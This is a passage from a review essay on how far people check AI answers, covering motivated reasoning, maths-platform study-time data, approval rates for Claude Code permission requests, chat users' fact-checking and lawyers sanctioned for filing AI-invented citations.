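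Confident wording may reduce scrutiny further. In *Critical or Compliant?*, participants reported errors in 40.5% of confidently worded explanations and 47.0% of neutral ones, while their agreement and trust hardly changed. Users could therefore have less reason to doubt a chatbot that both agrees with them and sounds certain.

### Whether stakes and prompts make scrutiny even-handed

The payment experiments described earlier used mazes, film details and other questions on which people had little reason to prefer one answer over another. They show how paying more for correct answers affects people who want to be right. But a person who asks a chatbot whether her symptoms are harmless or her business plan is sound usually wants the truth and also hopes for a particular answer.

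Much of the older research on accuracy goals has the same limitation. In experiments reviewed by Kunda, people who expected to justify their judgments, or believed that the judgments would affect someone, relied less on first impressions, and less on ethnic stereotypes when marking essays. People also tend to explain behaviour by a person's character even when she had little choice in how to act. In an experiment by Philip Tetlock, participants who expected to justify themselves were more discriminating. They drew weaker conclusions about character when the person had little choice but not when she had a great deal, whereas general caution would have weakened both conclusions.

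In Tetlock's experiments, telling people that they would have to justify their judgments reduced bias only if they heard this before they saw the information. If this also holds for AI answers, a reminder to verify placed underneath an answer may come too late to change how the user reads it, while a stake announced at the start would not. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, a disclaimer shown with the advice seemed to help, but participants had no preferred answer to the questions.

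Accuracy goals also failed in several of the experiments Kunda reviews. She argues that wanting to be right helps only people who have a better way of reasoning available and recognise that it is better. Without one, trying harder can make judgments worse. In one experiment, people who expected to justify their predictions gave more weight to irrelevant details than others did.

Careful thought may not protect a user who wants a particular answer, because she can use it to defend that answer. Kahan, in *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, argues that people's needs and goals can steer careful analysis as well as gut reactions. He notes that even expert scientists sometimes evaluate evidence in ways that favour the result they hope for. Prompting a user to think harder about an unwelcome answer might then only lead her to list more objections to it, which she can easily get by asking a chatbot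 for arguments on her side.

A betting experiment cited by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues gives some support to this worry. Participants bet on a judgment according to their confidence in it and could change the bet after seeing a partner's judgment. Even with money at stake, agreement raised their confidence more than disagreement lowered it, and they took account of how strongly a partner agreed but not how strongly a partner disagreed. However, the advice came from a partner rather than an AI, and only a comparison with people who had nothing at stake could show whether the money reduced the imbalance.

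More encouragingly, Rani and colleagues review experiments in which short prompts about accuracy made people better at telling true news from false. News often touches on politics, where readers may well prefer some answers to others. However, the participants were judging headlines, not an AI's replies.

Rani and colleagues also describe an experiment by Costello and colleagues, in which people explained why they believed a conspiracy theory, and a chatbot responded to their reasons with evidence. The conversations reduced belief by about 22%, and the effect lasted. It disappeared when the chatbot tried to persuade people without presenting evidence against the theory. Participants presumably did not welcome arguments against a theory they believed, yet many changed their minds at least partly. This fits Kunda's view that people give up a conclusion once they can no longer defend it. People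 may find it harder to search selectively when evidence addresses their own reasons than when they are only asked to think again.

Researchers have proposed two prompts that would direct scrutiny to different answers. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park and colleagues suggest using disagreement between the user and the model as a signal to examine the model's reasoning more closely. That would direct more scrutiny to answers users already tend to question and miss every error they share with the AI. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues suggest asking users why their first guess might be wrong, especially before an AI confidently confirms it. This would address shared errors, but it might also lead people to abandon correct answers. Neither team has tested its proposal.

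None of the experiments described here gave people a reason to want a particular AI answer and then added a stake or a checking prompt, so they don't directly show whether stakes or prompts make people scrutinise welcome and unwelcome answers equally. An experiment could test this by asking people who take a dietary supplement to judge AI answers about whether it works. The researchers would vary whether the answer was welcome and whether it was right, record what participants expected, and pay some of them for accuracy or prompt them to check.

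Studies would also need to report override rates separately for welcome and unwelcome answers. Suppose participants see 50 welcome and 50 unwelcome answers, all wrong. Without a checking prompt, they reject 10 of the welcome answers and 20 of the unwelcome ones. With the prompt, they still reject 10 of the welcome answers but now reject 35 of the unwelcome ones. The overall override rate on wrong answers rises from 30% to 45%, so the prompt looks successful, but participants are no better at catching errors in the answers they welcome. If they also reject more of the right answers that they dislike, the prompt has mainly helped them dismiss unwelcome answers.

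## Evidence from deployed tools and from users' own reports

Experimenters can calculate override rates because they know which AI answers are wrong. Researchers studying everyday use do not, so they look for other signs of scrutiny, such as how long a student spends on a problem, whether a programmer approves a command, or what workers say about their own habits. These signs suggest that unprompted checking is as patchy in real use as in the laboratory, but they provide much less evidence about whether people check the answers that most need it.

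### Study time with and without supervision

The largest body of evidence comes from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform with more than four million students a year. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) analysed 3.2 million records of students working on its problems between 2015 and 2025. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot in seconds, with problems that require reading and adjusting a graph on the screen. Changes in students' ability or in the curriculum should have affected both kinds of problem.

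Before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the difference between the time students spent on word problems and on graph problems was fairly stable. Afterwards, college students' time on word problems fell by about 2.8% a quarter relative to graph problems, or 26.9% over eleven quarters. The total relative fall was 31.3% among high school students and 9.0% among middle school students, with no detectable change among fifth-graders. Rismanchian and colleagues think older students changed more because they do more of their work alone and can use AI more freely.

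The researchers did not observe anyone using AI, and study time is only a rough stand-in for scrutiny. Students finish sooner if they copy an answer unread, but also if they ask for an explanation and follow it carefully. So the researchers also looked at what students knew, using results from an ALEKS test that places students in mathematics courses at more than 400 American colleges. Some students take it supervised at a campus testing centre, and others take it unsupervised.

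| Change on word problems relative to graph problems, over eleven quarters | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken to answer | None detectable | −11.6% |
| Odds of a right answer | −25% | +85% |

The first row uses 12.2 million responses. The second uses fewer than 10,000, because the researchers included only questions that the software had assigned at random, regardless of the student's performance. For someone who once had a 60% chance of answering a word problem correctly, these changes in odds mean a chance of about 53% under supervision and 74% without it. The fall in odds under supervision is the less certain change, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 44%.

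Worse teaching or weaker students would have lowered scores in both settings, so AI use is the most natural explanation for the opposite changes. Rismanchian and colleagues go further, arguing that students learned less because they had surrendered their reasoning to AI while studying. This is plausible, but the study times and the test results come from different groups of students, so nobody can link a student's copied answers to the questions that student later got wrong. They also cite a randomised trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, which supports the causal claim more directly. Among roughly 1,000 high school students, unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48% and lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%.

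Supervision is an external cue that gives students a reason to do their own thinking, but the supervised students were also barred from using AI. The change in response times disappeared when students couldn't use AI. This is good evidence that AI caused the change, but it doesn't show whether supervised people examine AI answers more carefully. To test that, colleges would have to assign supervision at random, let some supervised students use a chatbot, and record what they did with its answers.

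The unsupervised students had a real stake in being right, because failing to get into a course that counts towards a degree can delay graduation and add to tuition costs. But the test rewarded right answers however students obtained them, and the 85% rise suggests that the copied answers were mostly right. The copying may therefore have involved little overreliance, though students missed out on practice. Raising the stakes on such a test would give them more reason to copy.

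(Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.)

### Permission requests in a coding agent

Programmers who use coding agents see prompts to check many times a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can show a permission request before it runs a command, and the user approves or rejects it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click without reading, and published the figure to explain why it was replacing most of the requests with an automated check.

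An approval rate can show how carefully users check commands only if we know how many of the commands deserved approval. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them, so users who approve 97% are rejecting far more commands than safety requires. Some of those rejections will be changes of mind and others will be mistakes.

In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to do coding work in an artificial environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it would not run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests, as one would expect if people get used to prompts.

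This is much better evidence of careless approval than the 97%, and it resembles the laboratory results. If the testers rejected harmless commands as often as ordinary users reject requests in general (3%), their discrimination was about 11 points, close to the 13 points in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. That estimate combines data from two groups, because Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands. The testers also had no code of their own to lose. They knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful, but they didn't know that the evaluation was about permission requests. Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous command was random, so testers who saw it late may have differed from the others in ways besides having answered more requests.

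By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan is shorter than the work that follows from it, and a mistake in it affects all of that work, so it may be sensible for users to read plans closely and approve single commands with little scrutiny. But a rejected plan needn't contain an error. Often the user may have wanted something else, or realised on reading the plan that she had forgotten to ask for something.

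Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) describes a similar division of labour in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. A language model read the sessions and attributed each decision to the user or the agent. When the user seemed to be an expert at the task, the agent took about 12 actions between instructions, compared with 5 for novices. About 15% of novice sessions met Anthropic's strictest standard of success, which required evidence such as passing tests, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions with users at intermediate level or above.

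So people who leave more of the work to the agent are not necessarily careless, but this doesn't show that they could safely stop checking. The model rated users' expertise partly by what they asked the agent to verify and whether they corrected it, so users who scrutinised the work were more likely to be rated as experts.

#### Changes with experience

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic data in which new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, during about 9% of its steps compared with 5% for new users.

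Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which beginners approve each step and so seldom need to stop the agent, while experienced users let it run and step in when something looks wrong. This is reasonable, and would mean that approval rates miss much of experienced users' scrutiny. But users might also interrupt the agent to add a detail or because it is slow. The figures also don't show how many mistakes either group missed, and people who reach 750 sessions are those who liked the tool enough to keep using it.

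Watching the agent and stepping in works best when mistakes are visible and reversible. A programmer can usually undo a bad edit, so the loss from approving one (L in the model) is small, and the time spent reading every command may well outweigh it. If she sees 100 requests a day and reading each one properly takes 15 seconds, she spends 25 minutes a day reading. But if she approves commands without reading them, she also lets through the rare one that deletes a production database, and by the time she notices, it is too late to interrupt the agent.

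In Anthropic's data, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with permission requests bypassed altogether. The 97% approval rate covers only the requests that remained, so it includes few from the most impatient users and few for the most routine commands, which people have often approved in advance. If every command were counted, the share that users let through would probably be even higher, because impatient users would approve nearly everything and routine commands seldom deserve rejection.

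### How often chat users question an answer

Chats have no approve button, so researchers have to look for scrutiny in what users type. For its *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026) used language models to classify 9,830 conversations with Claude, each with several exchanges, from one week in January 2026. In the table below, an artifact is a product such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool.

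| Share of conversations in which the user... | All | With an artifact | Without an artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked facts that matter | 8.7% | 5.5% | 9.2% |
| Questioned reasoning that didn't hold up | 15.8% | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| Pointed out missing context | 20.3% | 15.8% | 21.0% |

People who were making something gave Claude more detailed instructions but evaluated the results less. The differences are only a few points, but they fit the idea that people check a polished product less because it looks finished. Anthropic suggests two other explanations. Facts may matter less for a page layout than for a legal analysis, and people may have tested the product elsewhere, for instance by running the code.

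That second possibility affects all the figures in the table. A chat doesn't show whether the user checked an answer about visas on the embassy's website, or compared it with what she already knew. The 8.7% is therefore a minimum for checking among these conversations, and it may be far below the true rate.

The figures are also shares of conversations, not of wrong answers. If Claude made no mistakes in most of these chats, a low rate of questioning was often appropriate. Users questioned the reasoning in 17.9% of the conversations in which they refined the work over several turns and in 3.2% of the others. Longer conversations give users more chances to object, and an objection is itself a way of refining an answer, so this difference does not show that refining an answer makes people more critical of it.

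Anthropic wants to test whether encouraging people to refine answers makes them evaluate those answers more critically. Until someone runs that test, these conversations mostly show what users do without that encouragement.

### Lawyers and invented citations

Chatbots sometimes invent court cases, and a lawyer who cites one in a brief can face a fine, professional discipline and public embarrassment. Invented cases are also easy to detect, because real ones can be found in a legal database. With so much at stake and such an easy check, lawyers should be especially likely to scrutinise AI answers, and many presumably do. Some who don't are recorded in a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin, which covers court decisions dealing with material invented by AI.

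Charlotin had identified 2,334 such cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). In April, the total was just over 1,200, according to KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026), which quoted him as saying that the rate was still increasing. It also reported that a lawyer in Oregon was ordered to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs, possibly a record for a federal court.

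#### What the count can show

A rising count of this kind doesn't prove that sanctions fail, because lawyers were also using AI much more. KSAT's *Appeals court flags AI-generated fake cases in San Antonio ISD lawsuit* (2026) cites a State Bar of Texas survey in which the share of attorneys using AI rose from 30% in 2024 to 62% in 2026. Suppose use rises by this much among 10,000 lawyers. If 1% of the 3,000 early users file an invented citation, there are 30 cases. If sanctions then make users check more and the share falls to 0.7%, the 6,200 later users still produce 43 cases. The count rises by almost half even though each user is 30% less likely to file an invented citation.

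Nobody knows the real shares, because nobody counts the briefs written with AI and filed without mistakes. The database also leaves out lawyers who caught an invented case before filing. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that it covers decisions in which AI produced invented material, not every fake citation or every use of AI in court. More cases may also come to light as judges learn what to look for and readers send him examples.

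Most of the people in the database may not be lawyers. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and cites an analysis in which 60% of the American cases involved people representing themselves. Such people have no law licence to lose, and someone who goes to court once in her life is unlikely to have heard about other people's fines. Sanctions could therefore deter lawyers without much reducing the total number of cases.

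The count has since begun to fall. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Neither this fall nor the earlier rise proves whether sanctions work. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better AI models and tools. If he is right, there are fewer errors to catch, and lawyers may be checking no more than before. But tests in Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* found no consistent decline in invented legal citations across OpenAI's GPT models, and GPT-5.1 did worse than earlier ones, at a rate of 6.57%. Tools can still improve even if the underlying model doesn't, for example by looking up each case in a legal database.

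Some of the fall may also be temporary. Charlotin had logged only 117 cases for the fourth quarter by 23 November, a pace of about 200 for the whole quarter. That would be a drop of almost half from the third quarter, which seems too sudden to be real. A delay in finding recent decisions probably explains part of it, and the third-quarter figure may rise for the same reason. Invented cases may also be giving way to errors that are harder to spot. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports the same decline and a legal scholar's warning that the risks now extend beyond hallucinations.

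#### Warnings that came and went

Individual cases reveal more about the cues because court orders describe what lawyers did after learning of a mistake. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) summarises a trademark dispute in which a defence lawyer filed a brief in June 2025 that cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. When the judge ordered him to explain, his reply contained another false citation, as did a further brief he proposed while the matter was pending. He had put his original brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. The judge entered a default judgment against his client in February 2026 and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $40,000 in October 2026.

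The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a Louisiana lawyer's draft before he had filed anything. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it through. The judge found seven more quotations that were false or misrepresented and fined him $1,000.

Both men had some reason to suspect the AI, and both responded to their warnings by using AI to look for the problem. In the model's terms, the error signal may have raised p, the perceived chance of an error, but the check they chose had a low d, the chance of finding one. The warnings signalled a problem but didn't specify how to check for it. Both cases come from a database of failures, so they can't show how lawyers usually respond, but they do show that a clear error signal and a serious stake together are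 sometimes not enough to produce an effective check.

The delay in feedback may matter too. Participants in Shaw and Nave's third experiment learned within seconds whether they were right, while a lawyer may not hear about an invented case until weeks after filing, or may never hear if neither the court nor her opponent looks it up. She could easily take the silence as confirmation that her citations were sound.

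The stakes are also usually lower than the largest penalties suggest. If a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour and each citation takes two minutes to check, checking a brief with 60 citations costs $600. If she risked only a $2,500 fine, checking would be worthwhile only when the chance of her including a fake citation and being caught was above 24%. The risk of a lost case, a disciplinary hearing or a ruined reputation makes checking worthwhile at much lower odds, but it can motivate her to check only if she thinks of it before she files.

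Some courts now prompt people to check AI-generated material by requiring them to certify that they have verified it, according to the National Law Review's *The Fifth Circuit Warned Lawyers to Verify Citations* (2026). The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has proposed a rule requiring human verification from January 2027. The Fifth Circuit rejected a similar rule in 2024, but has issued a notice reminding lawyers to check their filings. If the Tenth Circuit adopts its rule, researchers could compare filings there before and after the change with filings in a circuit that has no such rule. They would need to check a random sample of citations themselves, because a new rule may also make judges look harder and so find more fakes.

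### What workers say about checking

Logs and court orders rarely show why someone did or didn't check an AI answer. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft put that question to users in a survey, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025). The participants were 319 knowledge workers, people whose jobs consist largely of handling information, who used generative AI at work at least once a week. They described 936 real tasks and reported whether they had thought critically during them and how much effort this took compared with working without AI.

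Workers who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability reported more. The first result matches what Shaw and Nave found about trust, and here too the direction of cause is uncertain. Confidence might make people stop checking, but people also tend to be confident in AI on simple tasks that it does well, where there is less to check. The survey didn't measure whether the AI's answers were right, so it can't distinguish complacent workers from those who had judged the tool correctly.

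The reasons people gave fit the cost-benefit model fairly well. They said they checked to improve their work, to avoid harmful consequences and to develop their skills. The first two reasons concern L, the loss from an error, while the third is one of the long-run benefits that the model omits. Among the reasons for not checking, trust in the AI implies a low p, and lack of time implies a high c, the cost of a check. Some workers found it hard to assess or improve an answer in an unfamiliar field, which means a low d. Others thought a task too minor to need critical thought, or didn't see checking as part of their job.

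This agreement is encouraging for the model, but people do not always know what drives their behaviour. A worker who never thought of checking may later say that she had no time, because that sounds like a reason. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues also relied on participants to recognise their own critical thinking. Someone who glances at a fluent answer, accepts it and feels that she has reviewed it will report a check that a stricter observer would not count.

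### Reported and observed checking

The reliability of such reports depends partly on what people could lose by being honest. Rismanchian and colleagues cite an earlier study of 70 undergraduates whose coursework the researchers could examine directly. More than half of those who showed clear signs of relying on AI denied it. Large surveys of school students have also found little change in self-reported cheating since ChatGPT appeared, while the time high school students spend studying word problems has fallen by almost a third. This comparison is weaker evidence of misreporting, because the surveys cover different students from the study-time data and using AI for practice isn't necessarily cheating.

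In a case described in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026), a New York lawyer said in a sworn statement that her "typical" process included manually comparing case names and citations with the primary sources. The judge concluded that she plainly hadn't done so in this case, since looking up any of the invented cases would have exposed it at once, and fined her $2,500. People who answer survey questions about their habits may likewise describe how they work when they are being careful, without meaning to deceive.

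The students and the lawyer had strong reasons to deny relying on AI. Workers answering a research survey have much less to fear, so it would be wrong to assume that half of them are also misreporting. Errors in their answers are more likely to come from faulty memory or from misjudging how well a task went. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who searched for product information with a language model were more satisfied with the experience even when their decisions were less accurate. That satisfaction could easily bias their later reports of how carefully they had worked.

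Observed behaviour can instead understate how much people check. Participants in the survey by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues described comparing AI answers with outside sources and with their own expertise, and neither would appear in Anthropic's chat data. A worker could truthfully report that she checks most important answers, yet her chats could show almost no checking. The survey and the chat data may therefore both be accurate about what they measure, and the difference between them would not show how much people exaggerate.

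To measure that, researchers would have to observe how people handle particular answers and also question them about those same answers. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands came close. The researchers could have asked the 910 testers who approved the command whether they had read it. Their replies would have distinguished those who never looked from those who looked and saw nothing wrong.
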